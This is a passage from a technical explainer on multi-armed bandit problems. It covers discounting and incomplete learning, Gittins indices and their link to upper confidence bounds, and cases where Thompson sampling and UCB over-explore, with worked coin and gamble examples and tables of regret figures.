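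The agent's belief depends only on the difference between wins and losses so far. Each win multiplies the odds that the coin is good by 7/3, and each loss divides them by 7/3. The first toss sacrifices no expected reward, because the coin's expected payoff is also 0.5. After one loss, the probability that the coin is good is 30% and its expected payoff is 0.42, so the agent must give up some immediate expected reward to learn more about the coin.

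As in the earlier one-trial example, the agent learns nothing from the safe arm, so once it switches to that arm it never switches back. The agent therefore only has to decide when to switch, which is an optimal stopping problem. The best rule is to switch when losses exceed wins by some number k. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) uses the same argument, that an agent never leaves an arm it learns nothing from, to explain incomplete learning under any non-randomised rule that chooses an arm from the agent's beliefs alone.

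To find k, let x be the expected discount weight at the moment the coin first falls one loss further behind. For a coin that wins with probability w,

$$x=\gamma\left[(1-w)+w\,x^2\right],$$

because a loss puts the coin there at once, while a win leaves it two losses away. The smaller root is the right one. At γ = 0.9 it is 0.345 for the good coin and 0.805 for the bad one. The weight at the moment the coin falls k losses behind is $x^k$, so the agent spends a discounted time of $(1-x^k)/(1-\gamma)$ tossing. During that time a good coin earns 0.2 a step more than the safe arm, and a bad coin earns 0.2 less. Averaged over the two coins, the gain compared with always playing safe is

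$$\frac{0.1}{1-\gamma}\left(x_{\text{bad}}^{\,k}-x_{\text{good}}^{\,k}\right).$$

At γ = 0.9 this comes to 0.46 for k = 1, 0.53 for k = 2 and 0.48 for k = 3, so the agent should quit when it is two losses behind.

Setting γ = 1 in the equation for x makes x the probability that a coin ever falls one loss further behind. For the good coin this is the smaller root, 3/7. The chance that it ever falls k behind is (3/7)^k, a version of the gambler's-ruin formula. A bad coin is certain to fall k behind eventually, so the agent never keeps a bad coin for good, but it can permanently give up a good one.

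| γ | Effective horizon | Best k | Chance of abandoning a good coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4 | 3.4% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 7 | 0.3% |

### Why regret grows in proportion to time

An agent that has abandoned a good coin loses 0.2 at every later step. Before the first toss, its expected cumulative regret over T equally weighted steps is roughly

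$$0.25\,k+0.1\left(\tfrac{3}{7}\right)^k T .$$

The first term is the loss from testing a bad coin, which takes 2.5k tosses on average to fall k behind and loses 0.2 on each. The second term is the loss from good coins that the agent discards, and it grows in proportion to T for any k.

With k = 2, the best choice at γ = 0.9, the expected regret over 10,000 steps is about 184, compared with about 2.7 for an agent that waits until it is ten losses behind before quitting. But at γ = 0.9 the agent that waits earns only 0.11 more discounted reward than it would from the safe arm, while the agent that quits at two earns 0.53 more. The agent that waits does worse because it spends most of the heavily weighted early steps tossing bad coins.

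To stop regret from growing in proportion to T, the agent has to raise k as T grows. If k is about log T / log(7/3), the second term stays near 0.1 and the first is about 0.3 × log T. Regret then grows logarithmically, which Lai and Robbins showed to be the best possible growth for bandit problems in general. An agent with a fixed discount factor has no reason to raise k with T, since the number of steps that matter never changes.

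### When the agent learns whatever it does

Incomplete learning needs an arm that the agent can retreat to without learning about the others. Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2008), in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, studied a problem that has no such place. In their model, arm a pays

$$\eta_a+u_a Z+\text{noise},$$

where the agent knows every $\eta_a$ and $u_a$, and the only unknown is the single number Z. In the simplest case, one arm pays Z on average and the other pays −Z. A pull of either arm is then a noisy measurement of Z, and tells the agent as much about the arm it didn't pull.

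As long as no $u_a$ is zero, the agent's estimate of Z converges to the truth under every policy. Mersereau and colleagues also found that the greedy choice is optimal if the best arm leads the runner-up by more than γ/(1−γ) times the largest $|u_a|$ times the standard deviation of the agent's belief about Z. That standard deviation shrinks to zero, so the optimal and greedy policies eventually agree, and both settle on the best arm with probability 1. Even without discounting, the greedy policy's cumulative regret stays bounded for any given value of Z.

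(They add that, in the classical problem with independent arms, no policy is guaranteed to find the best arm. That goes too far. Robbins's schedule of endless scheduled trials does find it, though at a price that a discounting agent shouldn't pay.)

Incomplete learning becomes possible again if we add one arm with $u_a=0$, whose payoff the agent already knows. For normally distributed Z and noise, Mersereau and colleagues proved that if this safe arm would be the best choice for some values of Z, both the optimal and the greedy policy have a positive probability of settling on it for good when it isn't the best. The coin example likewise has one unknown and a safe arm. Information that arrives with each decision, such as the details of a varied stream of customers, can help the agent learn by leading it to try arms it would otherwise neglect.

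Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, found that in a broad class of discounted problems the agent's beliefs always converge. Under the optimal strategy, they converge to the truth in some cases but not in others.

An agent can also get stuck without ever giving up on an option. Suppose a seller who can charge any price is unsure which of two demand curves is real. The curves cross at a price of 10, where sales look the same under both, so she learns nothing by charging it. Suppose also that 10 is the best price for a seller who thinks the curves equally likely. If she starts 80% confident in one curve, her confidence may drift down towards 50%. Her price then drifts towards 10, and she learns less from each sale than from the one before.

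Loertscher and McLennan (2012), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, call this a learning trap. If her experiments are never informative enough to take her confidence below 50%, she ends up either certain of the curve she favoured or stuck at 50%. Under Bayes' rule, her confidence must average 80%, so she has a 40% chance of being trapped. If the curve she favours is the real one, the chance is still 25%. Loertscher and McLennan proved that such traps can catch an agent that follows the optimal policy with a positive discount factor, though their proof covers only factors close to zero.

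### Many agents in succession

So far one agent has made all the decisions. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) study the case where many people take turns and each cares only about their own few steps. Their examples include shoppers on a marketplace and people who share their experiences with an AI system.

The model has two arms that pay 1 or 0, and a new agent takes over every m rounds. Each agent sees everything that happened before and chooses the best policy for its own m rounds. Each pull has a small cost, and the agent can skip a round. An agent with several rounds has some reason to explore, because it can use what it learns before it leaves. One might hope these small amounts of exploration add up.

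With positive probability, the agents pull the better arm only a limited number of times and then never again. This is true for any episode length and any beta prior, the standard way to describe beliefs about a success rate. It holds whether an agent cares about the sum of its rewards, the best of them or the worst, as long as the cost of a pull is small enough. The expected regret of the whole sequence of agents therefore grows in proportion to their number.

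Suppose the first arm appears to give an average reward of about 0.6, and the second, which started with a uniform prior, has failed twice. An agent with three rounds could try the second arm, but even two successes would raise that arm's expected reward only to 0.5. The agent would still choose the first arm in the last round, so it has no reason to try the second. The next agent has the same evidence about the second arm and makes the same choice. If the first arm keeps its good record, no later agent will try the second, even if it is the better arm.

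Banihashem and colleagues call such failures typical, meaning that failures have a positive probability for every prior in their model, not only specially constructed ones. This doesn't imply that most sequences fail. The lower bound they prove on the probability of failure shrinks exponentially as episodes get longer.

Failure is also avoidable in some settings. For example, if each arm's reward is fixed and every agent has two rounds and keeps the better reward, the first agent tries both arms, and every later agent knows which is better.

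These failures are harder to defend than the single agent's. When one discounting agent abandons a good coin, it has judged its own later losses too small to justify more exploration. When early agents in a sequence skip exploring, they benefit and the losses fall on later agents. A platform that cared about all its users equally would want them to explore more than they would choose to.

### Is incomplete learning a defect?

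Qu and colleagues think discounting is a poor fit for the purposes that bandit theory set out to serve. They grant that it makes the problem easier, because the future looks the same from every step. But an optimal discounting agent may try the best arm only finitely many times, which violates Robbins's principle that every arm should be tried infinitely often. They say such an agent can do far worse than one using Thompson sampling when all steps count equally.

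They propose a different objective that also looks the same from every step but doesn't discount. Let $\rho_t$ be the shortfall that the agent expects on step t, given its beliefs at the time. The agent minimises the expected sum of the squares,

$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\rho_t^{\,2}\right],$$

and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its Bayesian regret satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\;\le\;\sqrt{S\,T}.$$

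Thompson sampling has a finite S, so the regret of the best policy under this objective can't grow faster than the square root of T.

Under this objective, permanently settling on an arm that may be wrong is infinitely bad, because the squares of the expected shortfalls add up without limit. In the coin example, an agent that quits when it has two more losses than wins still gives the coin a 16% chance of being good, so it expects a shortfall of 0.031 on every later step.

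When one arm is safe, Qu and colleagues have an exact formula for the best policy. The agent tries the uncertain arm with a probability equal to its expected shortfall from playing safe divided by the expected reward it gives up by trying, or with certainty if that ratio is above 1. When losses outnumber wins by two, a toss gives up 0.138 in expected reward, so the agent tosses the coin 22.5% of the time. Thompson sampling would toss it 15.5% of the time, and the optimal agent with γ = 0.9 would never toss it.

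In simulations with two arms and uniform priors, an approximate version of the policy had 30% less cumulative regret than Thompson sampling, a popular rule, after 20 rounds. That is a large improvement, though over a short run. The policy minimises an upper bound on regret rather than regret itself, so it need not be the best policy for any particular T. The square is a mathematical choice and doesn't describe anyone's preferences. A higher power would give a bound weaker than the square root of T, and a lower one would make the sum infinite for some priors under every policy.

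Qu and colleagues show that Thompson sampling with two arms amounts to solving a small optimisation problem at each step, with one term that rewards exploration. Multiplying that term by any constant other than 1 leads to incomplete learning under some prior, meaning that the agent commits to one arm for good while the other may be better.

Under discounting, settling on the wrong option can be optimal when learning more would lose more reward than it is expected to gain. Russo and Van Roy accept that a good algorithm may settle on an inferior action when identifying the best one isn't worthwhile. In the coin example at γ = 0.9, an agent two losses behind knows that it may be about to abandon a good coin. Learning the truth without having to toss would be worth 0.31. But the agent can learn only by tossing, and the next toss gives up 0.14 in expected reward and brings back only 0.04, even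 if the agent plays perfectly afterwards.

*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) contrasts the two traditions. Researchers who follow Robbins give priority to identifying the better arm over the reward lost in finding it. Those who follow Gittins trade the two off, using the discount factor to weigh them. So the objection has force when the discount factor is wrong. If γ = 0.9 stands for a real 10% chance that the game ends after each step, the chance of lasting even 100 steps is less than 3 in 100,000, so the regret of 184 at step 10,000 will almost never occur. If an analyst chose γ = 0.9 only because it made the mathematics easier, and the game actually runs for 10,000 steps, the agent will needlessly throw away 18% of the good coins.

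## Does the difference disappear for a patient agent?

Most of the difference disappears, but only within the agent's effective horizon. In the coin example, a patient agent rarely abandons a good coin, and its policy comes to match the one that minimises regret in a game as long as that horizon. At γ = 0.999, the agent should quit when the coin is seven losses behind. By the approximate regret formula given earlier, this is also the best stopping point for 1,000 equally weighted steps, with an expected regret of about 2. Quitting at four losses behind is best both at γ = 0.99 and for 100 equally weighted steps.

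But if the agent with γ = 0.999 keeps playing for a million steps, its expected regret is about 267, while an agent that waited until it was fifteen losses behind would have a regret of about 4.

### Fixed γ and rising γ

Letting the number of steps grow at a fixed γ is different from letting γ approach 1. In the first case, incomplete learning makes regret grow in proportion to time. Farias and Gutin (2022), in *Optimistic Gittins Indices*, prove that this can happen at any fixed γ, and their example doesn't depend on unlucky rewards. The agent knows that one arm has a mean reward of 0.5, and its prior gives the other arm a tiny chance of being better. If that chance is small enough, the agent never tries the other arm. If that arm is in fact better, regret grows by the same amount at every step.

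In the other limit, as γ rises towards 1, the effective horizon grows and the policy becomes more like a UCB rule for a game of 1/(1−γ) steps. Russo makes this precise for Gaussian arms, whose rewards follow a bell curve around an unknown average.

### Russo's theorem

Suppose the agent's belief about an arm's average payoff is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the noise in the rewards has a known variance. Keep that belief fixed and let γ approach 1. The Gittins index is then

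$$g = m+\Phi^{-1}(\gamma)\,\sigma+o(1),$$

where o(1) is an error that vanishes in the limit. The factor $\Phi^{-1}(\gamma)$ is the γ-quantile of the standard normal distribution, the number of standard deviations above the mean that a bell-curve quantity stays below with probability γ. A very patient agent therefore values an arm at roughly the average payoff that the arm has a probability of 1−γ of exceeding.

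A Bayesian UCB rule also scores each arm by a high quantile of its posterior. For a game of T equally weighted steps, theory suggests a quantile of about 1 − 1/T, which equals γ if T is the effective horizon.

The proof bounds the index above and below by the fees that two other agents would pay to play the arm. It's enough to consider a belief with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, because shifting and rescaling extend the result to other beliefs.

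The upper bound uses the same idea as the earlier bound on the index: a better-informed agent, which learns the true average payoff θ after a single play, will pay at least as much as the real one. At a fee of λ it expects to lose λ on the first play, and it carries on only if θ turns out to be above λ. Its highest acceptable fee solves

$$\lambda=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta-\lambda)^+\big],$$

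where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The expectation falls roughly like $e^{-\lambda^2/2}$ as the fee rises, while the weight of the future is about 1/(1−γ). The two sides balance when λ is close to $\sqrt{2\log(1/(1-\gamma))}$.

The lower bound comes from a simple plan in which the agent always plays the arm L times, then keeps it forever if its expected payoff is above the fee and quits for good otherwise. The agent is free to follow this plan, so the index is at least the highest fee at which the plan breaks even. Russo sets L to the noise variance times the square of log(1/(1−γ)). With a variance of 1, that is 22 plays at γ = 0.99, where the effective horizon is 100, and 48 plays at γ = 0.999, where it is 1,000. As γ approaches 1, the L plays take up a shrinking share of the horizon, but there are still enough of them to reveal θ almost exactly.

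The crude plan costs many times more than a single revealing play. But the gain depends on the fee through $e^{-\lambda^2/2}$, so lowering the fee makes up for the extra cost, and the reduction needed shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Both bounds therefore approach $\sqrt{2\log(1/(1-\gamma))}$, as does the normal quantile.

### How slowly the approximation improves

The convergence is very slow. The next table gives the normal quantile, the square-root expression, and the exact solution of the equation for the better-informed agent. The exact solution is an upper bound on the index of any Gaussian arm. All three are in posterior standard deviations above the expected payoff.

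| γ | Effective horizon | Normal quantile | √(2 log(1/(1−γ))) | Ceiling on the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.28 | 2.15 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.33 | 3.03 | 1.72 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3.09 | 3.72 | 2.44 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 5.26 | 4.12 |

The quantile is above the ceiling in every row, so it overstates the index. The excess is 0.61 standard deviations at a horizon of 100 and 0.63 at a horizon of a million. By the theorem, it eventually goes to zero, but it gets close only at discount factors nearer to 1 than an agent is likely to have.

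The true index can be well below the ceiling, because real arms don't reveal themselves in one play. Yao (2006), in *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process*, reproduces exact values from Gittins's tables. For rewards with a noise variance of 1 and little prior information, they put the index this many posterior standard deviations above the expected payoff:

| Plays so far | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 |
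|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.42 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Normal quantile, for any number of plays | 1.28 | 2.33 | 2.58 |

The theorem holds the belief fixed while γ rises. A real agent has a fixed γ and a belief that narrows as it plays, so the approximation gets worse with time.

A link between the Gittins index and upper confidence bounds explains the pattern. Chang and Lai (1987) found it in *Optimal Stopping and Dynamic Allocation* by studying a continuous-time version of the problem. Few bandit researchers knew of the paper. Russo, who wanted a shorter and more transparent proof, counted one citation of it in 2018, compared with more than 200 for Lai and Robbins.

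As Yao restates their result, the key quantity is s, the posterior variance divided by log(1/γ). When s is large, the index in the continuous-time problem exceeds the expected payoff by about

$$\sqrt{2\log s-\log\log s-\log 16\pi}$$

posterior standard deviations. After n plays with little prior information, s is roughly the effective horizon divided by n. So the agent's optimism depends on how many times longer its horizon is than its experience of the arm. After 100 plays at γ = 0.99, s is only about 1, and the agent has little reason left to explore.

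Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 has played an arm ten times and expects 0 from it, while a safe arm pays 0.5. The uncertain arm's Gittins index is 0.35, so the agent should take the safe arm. The quantile formula gives 0.74, so an agent following it would keep exploring. The formula also leaves out the variance of the reward noise, which the Gittins index takes into account. Below γ = 0.5 the quantile is negative, so the formula would penalise uncertainty, whereas the Gittins index is never below the expected payoff.

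An agent with a moderate γ has little need for the approximation. Edwards calculates a Gaussian index to better than three decimal places in 12 seconds for γ up to 0.99.

### What happens if γ goes all the way to 1

Kelly (1981), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One*, studied arms that give a reward of 1 or 0. As γ approaches 1, the optimal policy approaches a "least failures" rule, which plays the arm that has failed the fewest times and breaks ties in favour of the arm with the most successes. This fits the idea of an extreme upper quantile, since the number of failures matters more the further into the upper tail of its belief the agent looks. Only failures rule out a success rate near 1.

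Following least failures for ever leads to very high regret. With the earlier advertisements, which sell to 70% and 60% of customers, the rule keeps their failure counts equal, so it goes on showing the worse one to about 43% of customers. Over 10,000 customers, that loses about 430 sales.

An optimal agent with γ below 1 agrees with the rule only for a while before it settles on one advertisement. The higher its γ, the longer it keeps going back to the other. No discounting agent should therefore follow the limit of these optimal policies as γ approaches 1 forever, and a regret minimiser should avoid it too.

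### An index for a known last step

The Gittins index can be adapted to regret by replacing the discount factor with a fixed last step. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, analysed an index that depends on the number of steps left, m, and weights those steps equally. It is the fair charge described earlier, except that the agent must stop after at most m steps.

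No index rule is exactly Bayes-optimal when there are several unknown arms and a fixed last step. Suppose two steps are left, the noise variance is 1, and the agent's beliefs about two arms have variances of 1 and 0.5. If the agent expects 0 from the more uncertain arm, the index rule plays the other arm when that arm's expected payoff is above 0.08, while the Bayes-optimal policy does so only above 0.12.

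The rule still has low regret. For Gaussian rewards and a flat prior, Lattimore proved that its regret over n steps is at most a constant times

$$\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\left(\frac{\log n}{\Delta_a}+\Delta_a\right),$$

which is the same order of growth as for UCB. With any other Gaussian prior the regret also reaches this order as n grows, though a badly chosen prior can be costly in a short game. The constant may not be the best possible one. And the guarantee is for a sequence of policies, one for each n, so it belongs with the limit in which γ rises, where the policy is also allowed to change as the horizon grows.

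For two arms, Lattimore proved the same guarantees for the fully Bayes-optimal policy over n equally weighted steps. So the discounting agent's regret grows linearly because its effective horizon is fixed, not because it averages over a prior.

In Lattimore's simulations, with two to ten arms and 1,000 or 10,000 steps, the index rule had much lower worst-case regret than UCB or Thompson sampling. The index rule takes into account how many steps are left, so its allowance for uncertainty shrinks to zero as the last step approaches, while UCB's grows. But many agents don't know when the game will end. Lattimore points out that an exponential prior on the length of the game leads back to discounting, and thinks guarantees that hold at every horizon are unlikely to exist in that setting.

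### A discount factor that rises

Farias and Gutin remove the need to know the last step by raising the discount factor during the game. At step t, the agent uses

$$\gamma_t=1-\frac1t,$$

so its effective horizon is always equal to the number of steps so far.

They also replace the index with a cheaper upper bound, the optimistic Gittins index. The agent calculates this bound as if it would learn the arm's true average payoff after K more plays. With K = 1, the bound is the fee that the better-informed agent in Russo's proof would pay, and Russo credits that half of the proof to an analysis of their algorithm. For an untried advertisement with a uniform prior, the K = 1 bound is $(1-\sqrt{1-\gamma})/\gamma$. At γ = 0.9 this is 0.760, compared with a true index of 0.703. The bound falls towards the true index as K increases.

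Their main theorem shows that, for arms that pay 1 or 0 with uniform priors, the regret of this rule matches the Lai–Robbins lower bound for any fixed K, including the constant in front of log T. An earlier conference paper with the same title, by Gutin and Farias (2016), had proved this only for K = 1. It remained an open question whether the exact Gittins index with the same schedule also matches the bound. For a similar schedule that doubles the horizon in stages, Farias and Gutin proved only that the exact index's Bayesian regret is at most order $(\log T)^4$, while the best possible order is $(\log T)^2$.

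They compared their rule with Thompson sampling, Bayesian UCB and information-directed sampling, a rule by Russo and Van Roy that weighs each step's expected loss against what it teaches about the best arm. These are the average regrets:

| Rule | 10 Gaussian arms, 1,000 steps | 10 arms paying 1 or 0, 1,000 steps | 100 arms paying 1 or 0, 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic index, K = 1 | 49.2 | 18.1 | 287 |
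| Information-directed sampling | 55.8 | 19.0 | too slow to run |
| Bayesian UCB | 60.3 | 22.7 | 381 |
| Thompson sampling | 67.4 | 27.4 | 348 |

In the middle column, the optimistic index's lead over information-directed sampling is within the sampling error, but the index took 0.2 seconds per run, compared with 8 seconds for information-directed sampling. Replacing the optimistic index with the exact one lowered the regret only from 18.1 to 17.5. In all three experiments the arms' payoffs came from the same prior that the rules assumed, which favours methods that rely on a prior.

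The last column shows that rules with the same growth rate can still differ substantially. All three rules in it have the best possible growth rate, so the relative differences between them must eventually vanish. But the optimistic index's lead over Thompson sampling was 18.9% after 200,000 steps and still 17.4% after a million.

Raising γ during the game changes the objective. The experiments used $\gamma_t = 1-1/(100+t)$, which gives an effective horizon of more than 100 steps from the start. An agent that actually discounts at γ = 0.97 has an effective horizon of only about 33 steps, so it would explore too much under this schedule.

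## Why can Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds explore too much?

An agent using Thompson sampling or upper confidence bounds plays an uncertain arm because that arm could be the best one, even if the effective horizon is too short to recover the reward lost by exploring.

In the earlier example, a safe arm pays 0.6, and a new arm has probability 0.1 of always paying 1 and otherwise always pays 0. A Thompson sampling agent tries the new arm with probability 0.1 at each step until it has tried it once, whatever γ is. At γ = 0.9 the agent should never try the new arm, and Thompson sampling earns 5.93 instead of 6.00. At γ = 0.99 the agent should try it immediately, and Thompson sampling earns 63.2 instead of 63.5 because it delays the trial. The common UCB formula divides by the number of plays, so an agent using it has to play every arm once before the formula is defined, whatever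 γ is.

Qu and colleagues reduce Thompson sampling with two arms to an optimisation problem. In that problem, the term that rewards exploration is the covariance between θ₁ − θ₂ and its sign, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the arms' unknown average payoffs. This term measures how unsure the agent still is about which arm is better, on the scale of the reward at stake. It does not contain the horizon or the noise in future rewards.

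Ignoring the value of information can also lead to too little exploration. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), by Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, gives an example with k arms, where one gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. An extra arm gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the good arm, so playing it once identifies the good arm. Because the extra arm can never be the best, a Thompson sampling agent never plays it and instead eliminates the others one at a time. With k = 20 and γ = 0.9, the agent's total discounted reward averages 4.4, compared with 9.1 for playing the extra arm first.

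### A prize at one end of a corridor

The losses can be much larger when the agent has to follow a plan over several steps. Guez and colleagues imagine a corridor of 2x + 1 squares with a prize of 1 at one end. The agent starts in the middle, thinks the prize is equally likely to be at either end, and learns where it is only by reaching an end. This isn't a bandit problem, because each step changes the agent's position, so Thompson sampling here means drawing one possible corridor from the posterior and taking the first step of the best route in it.

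The optimal agent picks a direction and keeps going, so it reaches an end after x steps. An agent that draws a new corridor at every step in effect tosses a coin to choose its direction each time, so it needs x² steps on average. For x = 10, that is 100 steps instead of 10.

The tutorial uses a similar corridor but gives the agent only x steps before it returns to the middle. An agent that resamples at every step must draw the same direction x times in a row to reach an end in time. For x = 10, the chance is 1 in 512 per attempt. If the agent instead draws one corridor at the start of each attempt and follows its best route throughout, it finds out where the prize is on its first attempt.

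Guez and colleagues show that this remedy can fail under discounting. Suppose the agent starts one step from the left end, and a prize reached after n steps is worth $\gamma^n$. The optimal agent checks the near end first and walks to the far end only if the near one is empty, which is worth

$$V^*=\tfrac12\left(\gamma+\gamma^{2x+1}\right).$$

An agent that commits to a sampled corridor sets off for the far end half the time. Averaging over the four combinations of sampled and true prize position gives

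$$V=\tfrac14\left(\gamma+\gamma^{2x-1}+\gamma^{2x+1}+\gamma^{4x-1}\right).$$

The paper's $\gamma^{2x-2}$ should be $\gamma^{2x-1}$, because the printed exponent puts the far end one step too close. As the corridor grows, every term except the first in each bracket tends to zero, so V tends to half of V*.

These are the values for x = 10 and γ = 0.9:

| Policy | Start in the middle | Start one step from an end |
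|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.196 | 0.505 |
| Thompson sampling, new draw at every step | 0.010 | 0.352 |
| Thompson sampling, one draw kept until an end | 0.196 | 0.290 |

So committing to a sample fixes the first case but makes the other one worse. An agent that resamples can correct a bad draw on the next step, which matters when the near end is one step away. Neither version makes the obvious choice to check the near end first because it is close. Checking is useful only to an agent that is unsure where the prize is, and in any single sampled corridor the location is known.

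### Gambles with a large loss

A still simpler counterexample has just one decision. The agent can decline and get 0, or accept a gamble that pays c, a negative number, with probability p and 1 otherwise. A Thompson sampling agent accepts whenever it draws the world in which the gamble pays 1, which has probability 1 − p. Its expected reward is

$$(1-p)\,(p\,c+1-p).$$

Suppose a gamble is worth 1 with probability p = 0.5 and c = −10 otherwise, while declining it is worth 0. Thompson sampling accepts half the time, so its expected reward is −2.25. A UCB agent that scores the gamble by any quantile above the median values it at 1 and always accepts, so its expected reward is −4.5. A myopic agent does better than both because it declines.

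There is no later decision here, so information has no value. Minimising regret over a single step also means declining. The excess exploration therefore comes from Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds, not from the choice of objective.

Now suppose the same gamble is available at every step, and one try shows whether it is good or bad. Trying it lowers expected reward by 4.5 at that step. Half the time it turns out to be good and gives a reward of 1 at every later step, so the expected gain is 0.5γ/(1−γ). This exceeds 4.5 only when γ is above 0.9. Thompson sampling has a 50% chance of trying the gamble at the first step both at γ = 0.99, where the expected gain is much larger than the loss, and at γ = 0.5, where it is much smaller.

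Guez and colleagues then link many independent gambles in a loop, so that the agent returns to each one only after passing all the others. They use it to examine BOSS, an algorithm that draws K worlds from the posterior and takes the action that looks best in any of them. A BOSS agent accepts an untested gamble if at least one of its K draws shows it paying 1, so its expected reward at each new gamble is

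$$(1-p^K)\,(p\,c+1-p).$$

With K = 1, this is the same as Thompson sampling. With p = 0.5 and c = −10, raising K from 1 to 5 lowers the expected reward from −2.25 to −4.36, because more samples make the agent more optimistic.

In a loop of 50 gambles with γ = 0.99, the best an agent can do is decline every gamble, for a return of 0. If the agent resamples on every visit, Thompson sampling has an expected return of about −106, and BOSS with five samples about −146. The agent learns from each gamble it tries, but can't use what it learns until 50 steps later, when rewards carry 40% less weight. At this γ, trying the gambles would be worthwhile only if the loop had ten or fewer.

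If all steps counted equally, trying each gamble would be right. Trying a gamble adds 5 to expected regret once, while declining it adds 0.5 on every visit, so trying breaks even after ten visits to each gamble, or 500 steps. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is only 100 steps, or two trips round the loop.

### Noisy rewards

When rewards are noisier, an agent needs more plays to learn the same amount. Yao proves that the Gittins index of an arm with Gaussian rewards never rises as the noise increases. An agent with the less noisy arm could add random noise to its observations and then do whatever an agent with the noisier arm would do, so the less noisy arm must be worth at least as much.

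Suppose γ = 0.99, a safe arm pays 1, and the agent's belief about an uncertain arm's average payoff is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Only the noise varies in the next table. The last three index values match those given earlier for 10, 100 and 1,000 plays, because only the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of the belief matters.

| Variance of the reward noise | Gittins index | 0.99 quantile of the belief | Chance that Thompson sampling plays the arm |
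|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.72 | 2.33 | 16% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 2.33 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.55 | 2.33 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 2.33 | 16% |

The agent should try the uncertain arm when the noise variance is 10 and the safe arm when it is 100. In the noisier case, playing the uncertain arm once lowers expected reward by 1 and reduces the variance of the agent's belief only from 1 to 0.99.

A posterior-quantile UCB agent plays the uncertain arm in every row. Noisy past data keep its belief wide, but it ignores how noisy the next observations will be. If the noise variance is 100 and the results keep the agent's estimate near 0, the quantile doesn't drop below 1 until the agent has played the arm about 440 times. By then, nearly 99% of the discounted weight is on plays already made.

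The version of UCB based on the average so far can over-explore even more. For Gaussian rewards, its allowance for uncertainty is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. With a noise variance of 100, the allowance is 3.0 for an arm played 100 times in the first 100 steps, whereas the Gittins index of an agent with γ = 0.99 and little prior information is only 0.55 above the average. Russo, whose theorem links the Gittins index to UCB for very patient agents, warns that UCB rules "can engage in wasteful exploration" when the noise is large relative to the horizon.

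### What the guarantees cover

Guez and colleagues acknowledge that BOSS and the committing form of Thompson sampling have strong guarantees for expected regret, which is a different objective. For Thompson sampling in bandit problems, one of the cleanest results is in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*. For K arms and any prior, the Bayesian regret over T steps satisfies

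$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\;\le\;14\sqrt{KT}.$$

For some priors no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) gives a bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ on regret in a fixed world, without averaging over a prior.

With rewards between 0 and 1, regret over T steps cannot exceed T, so the bound of $14\sqrt{KT}$ is uninformative until step 392 for two arms and step 1,960 for ten. Both are long after the 33 or so steps that matter at γ = 0.97.

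The bound does say something about very patient agents. Thompson sampling doesn't depend on the length of the game, so averaging the bound over a game of random length, the other reading of discounting, gives

$$D_\gamma\;\le\;14\sqrt{\frac{K}{1-\gamma}}.$$

The average loss per step of effective horizon is therefore at most $14\sqrt{K(1-\gamma)}$, which goes to zero as γ approaches 1. For two arms, this bound is 0.02 at γ = 0.999999, but at γ = 0.97 it is 3.4, which is useless.

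Another kind of guarantee applies at every γ, but it bounds the expected number of mistakes, which are steps on which the agent doesn't play the best arm. Guha and Munagala (2014), in *Stochastic Regret Minimization via Thompson Sampling*, showed that Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes in expectation as the best possible policy when there are two arms or when a single play reveals an arm's reward. They conjectured that the same holds in general. Sellke and Valiant (2026), in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, proved it for any number of independent arms that change only when the agent plays them. They credit the proof to an early version of the AI model GPT-5.6.

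To see why the factor can't be smaller than two, suppose the rewards are so noisy that the agent learns almost nothing, and one of two arms is best with probability 0.95. Always playing that arm is wrong 5% of the time. Thompson sampling plays the wrong arm with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%.

The proof works backwards from the last step. Let $q_i$ be the probability that arm i is best, and $L^*_n$ the smallest expected number of mistakes over n steps. A Thompson sampling agent picks arm i with probability $q_i$, so its chance of a mistake on the next step is $1-\sum_i q_i^2$. Sellke and Valiant show that

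$$L^*_{n+1}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(1-\sum_i q_i^2\Big)+\sum_i q_i\,U_iL^*_n ,$$

where $U_iL^*_n$ is the smallest expected number of mistakes over n steps for an agent that first gets a free look at one result from arm i. Thompson sampling's own count obeys a similar equation, with the full chance of a mistake in place of half of it. So if the factor of two holds with n steps left, it also holds with n + 1.

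The theorem extends to any weights that never increase from one step to the next, which includes geometric discounting. This is a fairly good argument for a rule that doesn't use the discount factor γ, since the same policy is within a factor of two for every γ.

But some mistakes lose much more reward than others. In the single gamble with p = 0.5 and c = −10, declining and Thompson sampling both make a mistake half the time, so the theorem easily holds. Yet the expected regret is 0.5 for declining and 2.75 for Thompson sampling, and this ratio grows without limit as the possible loss increases.

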